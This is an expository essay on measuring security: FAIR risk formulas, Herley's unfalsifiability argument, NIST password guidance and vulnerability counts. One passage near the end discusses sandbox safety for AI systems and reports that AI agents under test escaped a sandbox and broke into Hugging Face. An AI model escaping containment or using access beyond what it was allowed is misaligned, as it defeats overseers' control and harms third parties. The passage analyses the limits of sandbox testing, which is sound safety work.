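These lists mostly record what research managers and invited experts believed. Vilhelm Verendel, then at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, examined the research itself in *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), a survey of 90 papers from 1981 to 2008 that proposed ways to represent security in numbers. Verendel classified each paper by its view of security (as a matter of economics or reliability, for example), what it tried to quantify, its assumptions, and how it tested its method. A test could use a theoretical argument, a simulation, an invented example or data from real systems. An invented example shows that someone can carry out the calculation, but it doesn't show that the answer is right.

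Verendel examined four assumptions that many of the methods had borrowed from other fields:

- **Independence** means that one event does not change the probability of another. If two barriers each stop 90% of attackers and work independently, 1% of attackers get past both. If everyone who can beat the first can also beat the second, 10% do.
- **Rationality** means that attackers choose whatever serves their goals best. A model that assumes they want money will dismiss an attack that costs more than it earns, though someone seeking revenge might carry it out anyway.
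- **Stationarity** means that the underlying probabilities stay the same over time, as the rule of three also assumes.
- **Additivity** means that the total is the sum of the parts, as in ALE. Scott gives a case where this would fail: a list of phone numbers and a list of email addresses may each be fairly harmless, but a thief who can link them may be able to get round a second login step.

The mortgage models of 2008 relied too heavily on two of these assumptions, independence and stationarity, even though their field had far better data than security has.

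Verendel found that researchers had not validated most of the methods against real data, so it was unclear whether the numbers described the security of systems in use. The hypothesis in the title is that numbers can correctly represent security. Verendel called it weak because researchers had hardly tested it, and did not claim to have refuted it.

In a January 2010 blog post, *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, the security author Adam Shostack replied that this hypothesis was too broad. Nobody can correctly represent a person's health in numbers either, but many aspects of health are worth measuring. Shostack suggested testing a more modest claim, for example that measurement can make breaches of confidentiality "less bad". His suggestion seems right and fits the narrower aims that Nicol and colleagues adopted two years later. But blood pressure is a useful proxy because doctors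 have followed enough patients to know how it relates to strokes, and few security metrics have a comparable record.

A commenter, Russell, pointed out that Verendel's criticism applied only to attempts to measure security as a whole, so the two positions were compatible. Russell had also asked researchers why they did not test their models. Some said they had to use methods their colleagues accepted, some had simplified their models to make the mathematics manageable, and others left testing to someone else. Russell's favourite example of work detached from evidence was the Gordon–Loeb model of security spending. Another commenter, signing as Cormac, predicted that repeating the survey in 2019 would find many more papers but still no firm conclusion.

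### A proposal to count harm first

Most of the lists focus on finding properties of a system that predict its security, whereas Scott would start by counting harms, sorted into financial loss, physical injury, disruption of services and compromised information. This is a more modest aim than predicting security performance accurately, which the Department of Homeland Security had defined as final success, but nobody can check a prediction without a record of what happened.

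The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the 2023 national cybersecurity strategy for lacking measures of outcomes. It suggested counting incident reports and operations against criminals. Scott objects that neither is an outcome, because the number of incident reports depends on how many victims come forward and the number of operations measures the government's own activity.

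Scott recommends adding consistent measures of harm to the incident reports that the law already requires. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose serious incidents, but only seven of the nearly 200 reports available when Scott was writing included an estimate of the cost. A separate law on critical infrastructure, which was not due to take full effect until 2026, gives operators 72 hours to report an incident. Few will know the full cost that soon, so the figures would have to come from later updates. Scott also recommends making one federal body responsible for collecting, analysing and publishing the results, much as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does for prices and unemployment.

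## FAIR: comparing attacker capability with the strength of a defence

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) multiplies the frequency of losses by their size, as ALE does, but it also breaks the frequency down into factors that include how strong the attackers are and how strong the defence is. An analyst can therefore enter a stronger control into the formula and calculate how much the risk falls. Jack Jones, who had run information security at several companies, created the method in the 2000s. The Open Group, a consortium that sets technology standards, and the FAIR Institute, which promotes the method, now publish versions of it.

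### How the formula works

The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* defines loss event frequency as the number of times a year that an attacker, an accident or a storm causes harm. Analysts calculate it by multiplying threat event frequency by vulnerability. Threat event frequency is the number of attempts a year, including those that fail, and vulnerability in FAIR is the probability that an attempt becomes a loss.

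A firm that has recorded both its attempts and its losses can get this probability by dividing the losses by the attempts. Without such records, the analyst compares threat capability with resistance strength. Both use a percentile scale from 0 to 100. An attacker at the 75th percentile is more capable than 75% of attackers, and a control with a resistance strength of 75 withstands all but the top quarter. The formula is then:

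loss event frequency = threat event frequency × P(threat capability > resistance strength)

Threat event frequency also has two parts: how often attackers come into contact with the asset and how likely they are to act once they do. That likelihood depends on what they expect to gain, how much effort they think it will take and how likely they think they are to be caught.

Loss magnitude is the cost of a loss event. Primary losses, such as staff time and replacement equipment, follow directly from the event. Secondary losses arise when other people react, for instance when customers who suffer fraud after a breach sue the payment company. Only some events lead to secondary losses, so the analyst estimates both how often that happens and how much those losses cost.

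The names of these quantities have changed. Resistance strength was called "control strength" in an early white paper and "difficulty" in a later textbook. The textbook's chapter *The FAIR Risk Ontology* lists all three names. The current edition, the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), calls vulnerability in the FAIR sense "susceptibility", which the Open Group already listed as a synonym. The new name makes it harder to confuse this probability with a software vulnerability.

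### The value of ten points

Suppose an online shop faces 12 attempts a year to break into its customer accounts. An expert judges that the attackers' capability is spread evenly from the 40th to the 90th percentile and that the shop's login system has a resistance strength of 70. Attackers above 70 will succeed, and they cover 20 of the 50 points in the range, or 40%. The shop can therefore expect 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 losses a year.

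The shop is considering a better login system, which the expert rates at 80. Only attackers rated between 80 and 90 can beat it, so the probability falls to 20% and the expected losses to 2.4 a year. If each loss costs $10,000, the new system is worth $24,000 a year.

All of that value comes from the expert's judgement that the new system is ten points stronger. Each point is worth $2,400 a year, so a rating of 75 would have halved that value. The estimate of the attackers' capability matters just as much. If it stopped at 80 instead of 90, the old system would allow three losses a year and the new one none.

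FAIR has no rule for deciding that a new login system is worth ten points. The FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Framework for Effective Cyber Risk Management* (2025) acknowledges that the original model does not describe how controls affect its factors and leaves the analyst to estimate those effects. As with ALE, the formula can calculate a control's value in money only after the analyst has made that estimate.

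### Ranges and simulation

Analysts usually enter ranges rather than single numbers. An expert might say that the shop will face at least 4 attempts a year, most likely 11 and at most 24. The PERT distribution is a common way to turn such estimates into a probability curve. Its average gives the most likely value four times the weight of each extreme, so here it is (4 + 4 × 11 + 24)/6 = 12 attempts a year.

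A computer then simulates thousands of years. For each year, it draws a number of attempts from the curve, then a capability and a resistance strength for each attempt. Whenever the capability is greater, it records a loss and draws a cost for it. The analyst can use the resulting spread of yearly totals to estimate, say, the chance of losing more than $100,000 in a year. This corrects one weakness of ALE, which can give the same figure for a firm with frequent small losses and a firm facing a rare ruinous one.

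The simulation doesn't make the expert's estimates more reliable. If the expert can only place the old login system somewhere between 60 and 80, the probability of a successful attempt lies between 20% and 60%, and the expected losses between 2.4 and 7.2 a year. Running 10,000 simulated years instead of 1,000 gives a smoother curve but doesn't narrow that range.

The FAIR Institute does not require expert estimates or PERT curves, and analysts can use security logs, industry figures or insurance claims instead. These can help estimate the number of attempts and the cost of a loss, but data that could place a login system at the 80th percentile is much harder to identify.

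### What a percentile measures

A percentile is meaningful only relative to a population, and the standards use different ones. The Open Group's summary of its terms ranks an attacker within a "threat community", a group with shared characteristics, such as a cleaning crew, but its example of a password's strength uses attackers in general as the population. The FAIR Institute's current edition compares each group with all attackers.

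The choice of attacker population can change the numbers a great deal. Suppose a control stops 700 out of 1,000 attackers, which gives it a resistance strength of 70. If the analyst adds 1,000 amateurs who run free attack programs, and the control stops them all, it stops 1,700 out of 2,000 and its strength rises to 85, though neither the control nor any of the original attackers has changed. The skilled attackers' percentiles rise too, so the analyst can still compare capability with strength after re-estimating both. But if one expert rates the attackers and another rates the control, each with a different population in mind, the gap between the two ratings is meaningless.

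The population of attackers is also hard to observe. In *An Experimental Approach for Estimating Cyber Risk*, Di Tizio, Massacci and colleagues (2020) quote the security researcher Richard Clayton's warning that records of attacks may show "dim attackers getting caught instead of smart attackers getting through". They propose running hacking competitions on a test network and counting how many teams break in. But the teams would be students or professionals, while real attackers are mostly criminals. Criminals may be less skilled, because the best hackers can earn good money legally, and they may give up sooner than a team that wants to win. Di Tizio and colleagues also looked at a professional skills test, but it takes over an hour and they knew of no published evidence that it measures skill at attacking.

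A successful competition would also make the percentiles unnecessary. If 4 of 20 comparable teams broke in, the analyst could enter 20% directly into the formula. The FAIR Institute itself describes threat capability as an abstract rather than empirical measurement.

The scale also shifts when attackers improve. Like the National Academies, the Open Group compares a defence to a rope, whose strength does not depend on its load, but concedes that security has no unit as well defined as pounds per square inch. A percentile is a poor substitute because it depends on what other people can do. Suppose someone publishes a tool that lets attackers between the 70th and 80th percentiles defeat the shop's new login system. The system's resistance strength drops from 80 to 70, and expected losses return to 4.8 a year. The attackers may all keep the same ranks, so an analyst who tracked only their percentiles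 would see no change.

Multiplying attempts by a probability causes another difficulty, because The Open Group assumes that the factors are independent and identically distributed. If 12 unrelated attackers each try the old login system once, the chance that they all fail is 0.6¹², or about 0.2%. If one attacker makes all 12 attempts with the same skill each time, there is a 60% chance that they all fail and a 40% chance that they all succeed. Both cases average 4.8 losses, but the shop will almost certainly suffer some losses in the first case and probably won't in the second.

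In practice the average changes too. A persistent attacker learns from each failure, and the shop may repair the weakness after the first loss. A stronger control can also change who attacks. If the weaker attackers give up on the new login system, the shop might face only three attempts a year, nearly all by people who can beat it. The probability of success per attempt would then rise even though the control was working well.

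### Ratings based on observed contests

The Elo system in chess measures relative strength without percentiles. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings gives the probability that one player will beat the other. *A Move in the Security Measurement Stalemate* (Pieters, van der Ven and Probst, 2012) proposes rating attackers and controls in a similar way. It draws on Item Response Theory, which researchers also use to rate children and maths problems on a common scale, based on which children solve which problems.

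In the usual chess formula, an attacker rated A beats a control rated D with probability

P = 1/(1 + 10^((D − A)/400))

If the attacker and the control have equal ratings, the attacker succeeds half the time. If the control is rated 200 points higher, the attacker succeeds about 24% of the time. Because that success is less expected, it raises the attacker's rating by much more than beating a weak control would, and lowers the control's rating by the same amount. With a typical setting, the change is about 24 points. The ratings therefore become more accurate with evidence, and a control's rating falls when attackers get better at beating it.

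It is hard to collect enough contests to calculate the ratings. In chess, the players and results are known, but a firm may not know who attacked it, whether two attempts came from the same person, or whether a quiet attempt succeeded. A single rating is also too simple if attackers have different skills. Someone who is good at deceiving helpdesk staff may be bad at finding software flaws, and would need a separate rating for each. The method seems best suited to exercises in which the organisers can see every attempt.

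A similar curve gives no new information when the analyst starts from an assumed probability and calculates the gap between capability and resistance. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) applies FAIR to the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts. It takes a success probability of 0.739 from a severity score and calculates that capability must exceed resistance by ln(0.739/0.261), or about 1.04. Nobody measured the attackers or the defence, so the gap only restates the assumed probability.

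### A later model of how controls work

In 2021 Jones introduced an extension called the FAIR Controls Analytics Model, or FAIR-CAM. It sorts controls into those that directly prevent, detect or limit losses, those that keep other controls working, such as audits, and those that help people make decisions, such as threat reports. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM)* (2025) rates a control on its capability (how well it works as designed), coverage (the share of assets it protects) and reliability (how consistently it works when needed). Calling the first of these "intended strength" avoids confusion with threat capability.

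The model also describes how controls depend on one another. Detection requires both a log of events and someone who reads it, so neither helps with detection without the other. A firm can prevent a loss either by keeping the attacker away or by withstanding the attack, so prevention can still work if one of these fails.

Reliability is the easiest of the ratings to measure. The FAIR Institute's *An Overview of FAIR-CAM* calculates it from the number of times a year a control breaks down, F, and the average number of days before someone repairs it, D:

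reliability = (1 − F/365)^D

The FAIR Institute illustrates this with a web application firewall, a filter that blocks malicious requests to a website. Without the filter, a hypothetical firm has a 10% chance each year of a $10 million loss. The filter breaks down twice a year, and the firm checks it every 90 days, so each failure lasts 45 days on average. Its reliability is (1 − 2/365)⁴⁵, or 78%, so the chance of a loss falls to about 2%, and the filter is worth about $800,000 a year. Weekly checks would shorten the average failure to 3.5 days and raise reliability to 98%.

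This improves on guessing percentiles, because a firm can check its own records to see how often a filter fails and for how long. The FAIR Institute says that the approach replaces the "classic" way of deriving vulnerability in the FAIR sense and is easier to support with evidence. But the example assumes that a working filter stops every attack, despite a caveat that such filters do worse against sophisticated attackers. If a working filter stopped only 70% of attacks, the chance of a loss would fall to about 4.5%, and the filter would be worth about $550,000. The intended strength is still a judgement about attackers, and about $250,000 a year of the filter's estimated value depends on it.

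Coverage and reliability percentages also overstate protection if attackers can look for the gaps. A login check on 80% of accounts may achieve little against someone who can find the other 20%. Likewise, the filter's 78% reliability is its chance of working on a random day, but an intruder who tries every day will eventually find it broken. The FAIR Institute does note that systems under frequent attack can tolerate fewer and shorter breakdowns.

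*Control Physiology*, a 2026 paper, says FAIR-CAM had until then been only theoretical, and tests its formula by simulating a hospital facing ransomware. The simulated controls' effectiveness differed from the formula's answer by about 17%, mainly because outside events made several controls fail together. Expected losses rose about 2.8 times when the hospital had too few engineer-hours for repairs. The simulation shows the formula leaves out some important effects, but it includes no real losses, so it can't show whether either answer is right.

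### Whether smaller guesses are better guesses

Richard Bejtlich, a specialist in detecting intrusions, raised the best-known objection to FAIR in 2007. In *Thoughts on FAIR*, a post on his TaoSecurity blog, he worked through an example from the method's white paper. A bank's human resources executive has left a password on a sticky note on a monitor, and the analyst is assessing the risk from the cleaning crew. The white paper rates the likely frequency of misuse as low, the cleaners' capability as medium and the strength of the control as very low, then estimates a worst-case and a probable loss.

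Bejtlich counted five guesses and asked, for instance, why the cleaners' capability was rated medium and not low. A password on a note plainly has no protection, but Bejtlich doubted that anyone could judge a web application firewall as easily when attacks change every week. Bejtlich ended the post by asking how "a framework that relies on arbitrary inputs" can "produce non-arbitrary output".

The white paper had anticipated some of this. Like ALE's defenders, it acknowledged that good data was lacking, but it said FAIR aimed for accuracy, not precision. The FAIR Institute later illustrated the difference with estimates of a person's income. A range of $80,000 to $300,000 is accurate if it contains the true figure, whereas an estimate of $745,322.78 is precise but may be wrong.

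Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who writes about measurement, adds that people can learn to give ranges that reflect how uncertain they are. In calibration training, they answer quiz questions with ranges they are 90% sure contain the answer, then check whether about nine in ten of the ranges contain it. This gives an expert's ranges a track record, which answers part of Bejtlich's complaint. But no one learns the true percentile of a login system, so experts get no feedback on that kind of estimate, and good quiz results are weak evidence that they are skilled at it.

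The evidence on decomposition is mixed. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that breaking a problem into factors improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain values, but not on six others. Its own experiments, which collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people, again found an improvement on the extreme and uncertain problems. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, business students did better on 32 general knowledge questions when they built up a probability from its parts, but these questions had known answers and involved no opponent. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a review posted on an internet forum, says that researchers have rarely compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group.

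Splitting an estimate into parts should help when the combined error of the parts is smaller than the error of a direct estimate. Suppose an expert's direct estimate of loss frequency is typically wrong by a factor of ten, which is an error of 1 on a base-ten logarithmic scale. The expert instead estimates two quantities whose product is the loss frequency, each with a typical error of 0.5, or roughly a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the product is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, which is a factor of about five instead of ten.

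If both errors come from the same mistaken belief, they add up to 1 and the expert has gained nothing. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplying estimates is especially sensitive to correlated errors. If each factor is almost as hard to estimate as the whole, with an error of 0.9, the product is typically wrong by a factor of almost 20.

Bejtlich's objection is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it applies to the lowest level of FAIR. Splitting losses into attempts and the share that succeed helps if the firm can count attempts in its logs, but further splitting that share into threat capability and resistance strength replaces one hard estimate with two that are probably harder.

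### Forecasts and later losses

Bejtlich also asked whether anyone had tested FAIR's results against other methods. There still appears to be no published study comparing FAIR forecasts with the losses that followed. Such a study would need many forecasts, because one year can't show whether a 10% estimate was right. If the estimates are accurate, about ten of every 100 independent events given a 10% chance should occur. Firms that sell risk software presumably hold enough old forecasts to try this, but *A cyber risk economics model for organization-wide risk management* (Xin, He and colleagues, 2026) found that several leading products do not fully reveal the assumptions behind their figures.

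Xin and colleagues tested their FAIR-based model on the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit reporting company, and their estimate of the loss fell within the range other sources had reported. They already knew that the breach had happened and roughly what it had cost, so the test shows that the model can produce a plausible figure but doesn't show that it could have predicted the loss.

The closest thing to a real test covers only frequency and replaces the experts with machine learning. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (Peters and Eian, 2026) used 12 weeks of security data on 110,924 computers at 23 organisations. Each week, a model estimated each computer's probability of being involved in a security incident the following week, and the paper compared these estimates with what happened. Given one computer that had an incident and one that did not, the model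 ranked the first as riskier about 90% of the time. Its probabilities also closely matched the observed rates.

The model was more than 99.8% accurate, but a model that always predicted "no incident" would have been right almost 99.9% of the time, because only 0.134% of the weekly records involved an incident. The ranking result is more informative, and it suggests that a firm's own data can predict where incidents will occur. But Peters and Eian did not estimate the cost of the incidents, and they counted only those that the security company's analysts had reported. They also did not test what would have happened to the same computers with a different control, which is the comparison the shop needs before it pays for a new login system.

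## Password rules and the argument that security claims cannot be falsified

Organisations adopt many controls without using FAIR or any other formula, because an expert considers them necessary or a standard lists them as necessary. For decades, password rules were among these controls. Users had to mix letters, digits and symbols, choose a different password for every account, never write one down, and change them all regularly. Herley (2016) argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that if such rules were unnecessary, no observation could show it.

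### The argument in five steps

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some conceivable observation would prove it wrong. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, applied this test to the claim that a measure is necessary for security:

1. A system is secure if it will avoid harm in the future. A break-in shows that it is insecure, but a clean record never shows that it is secure, because the break-in may be still to come.
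2. If a measure is necessary for security, every system without it is insecure.
3. To refute the claim of necessity, someone would have to find a secure system that lacks the measure.
4. Nobody can observe that a system is secure, so no observation can refute the claim.
5. New attacks can therefore give people reasons to add measures, but no observation can give them a reason to drop one. Useless measures accumulate along with useful ones.

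Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Someone who thinks longer passwords are necessary can reply that no thief has guessed it yet, and could say the same after fifty years. The reply could be proved false only if it included a deadline, such as "someone will guess it within ten years."

Claims that a measure is sufficient are different, because a single breach refutes them. The claim that random passwords of more than 40 characters are always safe from guessing would be false if someone guessed one. But a thousand such passwords that nobody has guessed can seem to support both the claim that they are long enough and the claim that nothing shorter will do. An adviser who has found a measure that works can therefore start calling it necessary without risk of contradiction.

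Defining security differently does not solve the problem. If a secure password is one that withstands 100 trillion guesses, an analyst can prove that one password is more secure than another, but not that anyone will ever make that many guesses. Formal proofs also depend on assumptions about attackers. A successful attack can disprove the assumption that attackers cannot solve a certain mathematical problem, but no observation can disprove the assumption that they can steal a website's password file.

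### A hundred passwords to memorize

People who treat every sufficient measure as necessary can demand the impossible. Using a different password for each account stops a thief from using a stolen password elsewhere, and random passwords are hard to guess. Florencio, Herley and van Oorschot explain in *Password Portfolios and the Finite-Effort User* why nobody can follow both rules from memory as the number of accounts grows.

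Herley gives the figure for 100 accounts whose passwords have 40 random bits each. A bit is the information in one coin toss, and 40 of them make a password about as strong as eight or nine random lower-case letters. The user must remember the passwords and also which account each belongs to. There are 100! ways to match them up, so the total is

100 × 40 + log₂(100!) ≈ 4,000 + 525 = 4,525 bits

This is like memorizing the first 1,362 digits of pi.

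The task is impossible only because users must obey all the password rules at once. Someone allowed to write passwords down or keep them in a password manager (a program that stores them) has almost nothing to memorize. Claims that a rule is necessary don't help anyone decide which rule to relax, because each claim depends on its own untestable assumption about attackers. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who disagreed widely about which advice to users was most important.

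### How NIST came to ban its old rules

In 1978 the computer scientists Robert Morris and Ken Thompson noticed that people chose English words as passwords, and recommended adding capitals, digits and special characters. They assumed this would push users towards random-looking strings. Herley and van Oorschot write in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that hardly anyone checked this assumption for three decades. One reason was that Morris and Thompson had also recommended storing passwords only in scrambled form. This was good advice, but it meant administrators couldn't see what their users chose.

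Researchers eventually obtained better data from stolen password databases and from an anonymized set covering 70 million Yahoo users. Users turned out to respond to the rules in predictable ways that attackers can guess. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants to use "password", changes it to "Password1" when the site requires a capital and a number, and adds an exclamation mark when it requires a symbol.

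Forced password changes had a similar weakness. They are meant to lock out a thief who has an old password, which works only if the thief can't guess the new one. Herley and van Oorschot cite an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues easily guessed many new passwords from the old ones.

NIST had helped to spread the rules on character types, but in 2017 it advised against both these rules and periodic password changes. CaptainDNS, a technology vendor, points out that in July 2025 NIST replaced "should not" with "shall not", which turned the advice into a prohibition for any organisation that wants to comply with the guidelines. Sites must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

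### Whether the reversal refutes Herley

The reversal shows that organisations can drop a security rule because of evidence, so the fifth step of the argument is too strong. Researchers tested the rule's assumption that users would choose new passwords unrelated to their old ones, which they could do because users' behaviour is observable. The first four steps are unaffected, because nobody found a password that was certain to stay safe without regular changes.

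Evidence about outcomes is weaker. In a separate article on company networks, Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot report that firms with strict rules on character types appear to fare no better than firms without them. The two groups may differ in other ways, and a defender of the rules could say that attackers have not exploited the weaker passwords yet. The finding still matters to a firm deciding whether the rules are worth the trouble, because the firm can drop a measure that seems to help little without proving that it doesn't help at all.

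Even so, NIST's reversal came 39 years after Morris and Thompson's recommendation. The rules had annoyed almost everyone who used a computer, which gave researchers a strong reason to study them. A setting that only a few server administrators see is unlikely to attract as much attention, so a useless one could probably survive longer.

NIST kept forced changes for when someone else may know the password, the one situation in which they should clearly help. It also added requirements. According to Rolling Thunder Security, a website that compares the 2017 and 2025 editions, the minimum length of a password used on its own rose from 8 characters to 15. NIST allows 8 if the user also needs a second login step. Sites must also reject passwords that appear on a list of common or stolen ones.

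In the appendix on password strength, NIST supports these requirements by describing how attackers guess passwords, and points out that they can test many billions of guesses per second against a stolen file. It gives no figures on how often attackers take over accounts with passwords of different lengths. Fifteen characters may well be a sensible minimum, but without such figures it is hard to see how NIST would find out if ten were enough.

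### Claims that can be tested

Herley also considers the weaker claim that a measure improves security. A study could compare people who use the measure with people who don't, but supporters can usually explain away a finding of no difference. They can say that the measure hasn't been needed yet, like lifeboats on a ship that hasn't sunk, that attackers have found an easier route for now, or that the attack is too rare for the study to detect. Herley proposes that supporters say in advance when the measure should make a visible difference, and accept that they were wrong if it makes none.

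Many useful security claims can be falsified, including claims about the size of a control's effect. Suppose a security firm says that quarterly password changes halve the number of account takeovers within a year. A company with 200,000 accounts could require the changes for a random half of them. If the claim is true and attackers take over 1,000 accounts in the half without forced changes, they should take over about 500 in the other half. A count close to 1,000 there would refute the claim, because chance would normally shift the count by only a few dozen. Researchers have tested anti-phishing training in randomized trials of this kind.

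For rare attacks, such claims are falsifiable in principle, but testing them requires very large trials. Herley's example is an attack that affects one user in a million each year. A year-long trial would need about 47 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that a control halves this rate. Few organisations could run such a trial, so a false claim might never be refuted.

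The argument also sets a stricter standard than most decisions require. If ten million accounts without a particular protection go a year without a takeover, this doesn't prove that any of them is secure. But by the rule of three, the yearly takeover rate is probably below 3 in 10 million, provided that the accounts are independent and attackers don't change their behaviour. A manager could reasonably drop an expensive protection on that evidence. Herley's argument is therefore convincing against claims that a control is necessary and vague claims that it improves security, but it gives no reason to reject measured estimates of how much a control reduces losses.

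### The wider debate about a science of security

Herley and van Oorschot extended the criticism from security advice to security research. They mainly objected that researchers confuse mathematical results with facts about the world. A proof applies to a model, and only observation can show whether a real system matches that model. For example, researchers had proved a variant of SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers, to be secure. Others then found an attack that exploited differences in how real programs report errors, which the model had ignored.

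Herley and van Oorschot also criticize studies that use a proxy measure without asking whether it affects harm. For example, a study may count a warning as effective if more users obey it, without checking whether those users suffer fewer losses. Similarly, papers that demonstrate a new attack show that it is possible but often don't identify who, if anyone, should pay to defend against it. Herley and van Oorschot would prefer researchers to state what evidence would prove their claims wrong. The organisers of one workshop tried for three years to get authors to state their hypotheses explicitly, but had almost no success because enforcing the rule would have left the workshop with no papers.

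Some researchers argue that security can't be held to the standards of other sciences because its opponents adapt. Herley and van Oorschot answer that disease-causing organisms evolve too, and biologists still test their theories. This seems right, although it can be hard to judge whether a theory is falsifiable. Popper once described Darwinism as untestable and later changed his mind.

In *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, Böhme (2024) accepts that nobody can guarantee the security of a real system, but proposes a way to make progress. Defenders should protect a system, look for an attack that still works, repair both the system and the method that failed to prevent the attack, and then look for another.

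Böhme's examples include seL4, the core of an operating system, which has 8,700 lines of code and a 200,000-line proof. The proof was meant to guarantee that programs could not leak secrets to one another. Four years later, researchers discovered Spectre, an attack that uses tiny differences in how long a processor takes to run a program to work out secrets. The proof had not covered timing. Böhme's method would add timing to the list of properties to check, ideally in a way that covers other timing attacks as well as Spectre.

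This method works well for correcting claims that a protection is sufficient, and it deals with specific failures that a general demand for falsifiability would not identify. But it doesn't answer Herley's point about necessity, because every successful attack gives defenders something to add and the method has no step for finding which protections they could remove. It also depends on how hard people look for attacks. Böhme proposes that firms offer rewards for flaws, so that an unclaimed reward shows roughly how much it would cost to find one. The inference is weak if attackers can earn more elsewhere, and Böhme reports that brokers have offered millions of dollars for ways to break into phones.

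### Recent uses of the argument

In *Uncertainty in security*, a lecture at the University of Amsterdam, Dekker (2025) applies Herley's argument to whole organisations. Dekker, who was also head of information security at the bank ABN AMRO, observes that executives are easily persuaded to add a control, while anyone who proposes removing one can't refute the objection that this will make the organisation less secure. New European laws make executives personally liable for some security failures, which gives them another reason to keep existing controls. Overlapping controls therefore accumulate, and Dekker argues that this causes computer systems to age and decay, a process he calls "cyber senescence". He fears that they could eventually become too complex to protect.

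Controls can themselves cause harm. In 2024 a faulty update to a security product from the firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. But the product was in active use and many customers wanted it, so the crash is not evidence that firms keep controls they no longer need. Dekker does not measure how many controls are wasteful. The lecture also links Herley's result to Gödel's theorem that some mathematical truths cannot be proved within a given system, although Herley's argument depends only on the fact that nobody can observe the future.

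*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running an AI system. In logic, a Π₁ statement is a claim about every case, such as "no input lets the system escape", and a Σ₁ statement is a claim that at least one case exists, such as "some input lets the system escape". A single escape proves the Σ₁ statement, but no finite number of tests proves the Π₁ statement. One such escape happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

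The paper compares this with a computer search for a mathematical proof. Mathematicians don't conclude from a failed search that no proof exists, but defenders do treat a sandbox's clean record as evidence that nothing can escape. A clean record can be some evidence, as the rule of three shows, but only about attempts like those already made. A more capable system may try something that no earlier test included.

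## Counting and scoring software vulnerabilities

Security teams spend much of their time on software vulnerabilities, which are unusually easy to count. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known flaw an identifying number. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists these flaws and adds details such as severity scores. Firms use the records to decide which flaws to fix, or patch, first. Patching is a control, so ideally the records would show how much risk each patch removes.

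### Why raw counts mislead

A program with 40 known flaws may be less secure than one with 10, or more people may have searched it for flaws. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla reports that in 2003 a NIST database listed 183 flaws for Red Hat Linux and 27 for Slackware Linux. Both are operating systems assembled largely from the same free software. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference in security, but researchers probably also paid more attention to Red Hat because it was more popular with businesses.

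The total also depends on what counts as one flaw. *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter's study of the operating system OpenBSD, counted closely related flaws as one if they were found within a few days of each other. When an outside supplier fixed several secret flaws in a single update, the study counted the update as one flaw because the details were unavailable. Vendors can also fix flaws without telling anyone, as OpenBSD's developers did many times during an early audit. A vendor that discloses every flaw can therefore look worse than one that fixes some silently.

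Better security can raise the number of reported flaws. OpenBSD version 2.4 added software for encrypting connections, and people eventually reported 33 flaws per million lines of the code new to that version, compared with 8.6 for the code the study started from. Ozment and Schechter suggest that security features attract more scrutiny. Other improvements, such as placing data at random locations in memory, make flaws harder to exploit without reducing their number.

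### Whether finding flaws makes software safer

In 2004 Rescorla questioned whether searching for flaws was worth the effort. Publishing a flaw with its fix also tells attackers about it, and they can use it against anyone who is slow to patch. Call the cost of those intrusions C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet and an attacker discovers the flaw later, there is first a period of secret attacks, costing C_priv, and then the same public phase. If p is the probability that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, publishing reduces the expected cost only if

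p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the secret attacks cost a tenth as much as the public phase, p has to exceed 1/1.1, or 91%.

Rescorla couldn't observe p directly, but reasoned that if people were finding a large share of a program's flaws, new discoveries should become rarer as fewer flaws remained. He examined 1,391 flaws, grouped by the year they entered the software, and looked separately at four operating systems. None of the four systems showed a clear overall decline in discoveries. Among the groups of flaws introduced in each year from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed one. The data were consistent with a constant rate of discovery, so Rescorla found no good evidence that looking for flaws was worthwhile, though he did not claim to have shown that it was useless.

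A mailing list reader objected that different people often find the same bugs, and Rescorla replied that nobody had studied this enough. The question matters more now because researchers and attackers who use similar AI models may be more likely to find the same flaws.

Ozment and Schechter used better data to look for a decline. They searched OpenBSD's source code by hand to work out when each of 140 flaws had entered it. Of these, 87 were already present when the study began in 1998. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the 7.5-year study to 28 in the second, but people took at least 2.6 years to report half of them. A statistical model suggested that about a third of the older flaws were still undiscovered at the end.

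This is good evidence that reports became rarer, but weaker evidence that the code became safer. If researchers had spent 5,800 hours searching in the first half and 2,800 in the second, they would have found one flaw per 100 hours in both halves. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that they had no data on search effort. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They found that both became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

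Neither study refutes Rescorla's main argument. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because its developers were unusually careful about security, so other software may not follow the same pattern. Even where the number of remaining flaws is falling, publishing a flaw reduces intrusions only if attackers were likely enough to find it themselves.
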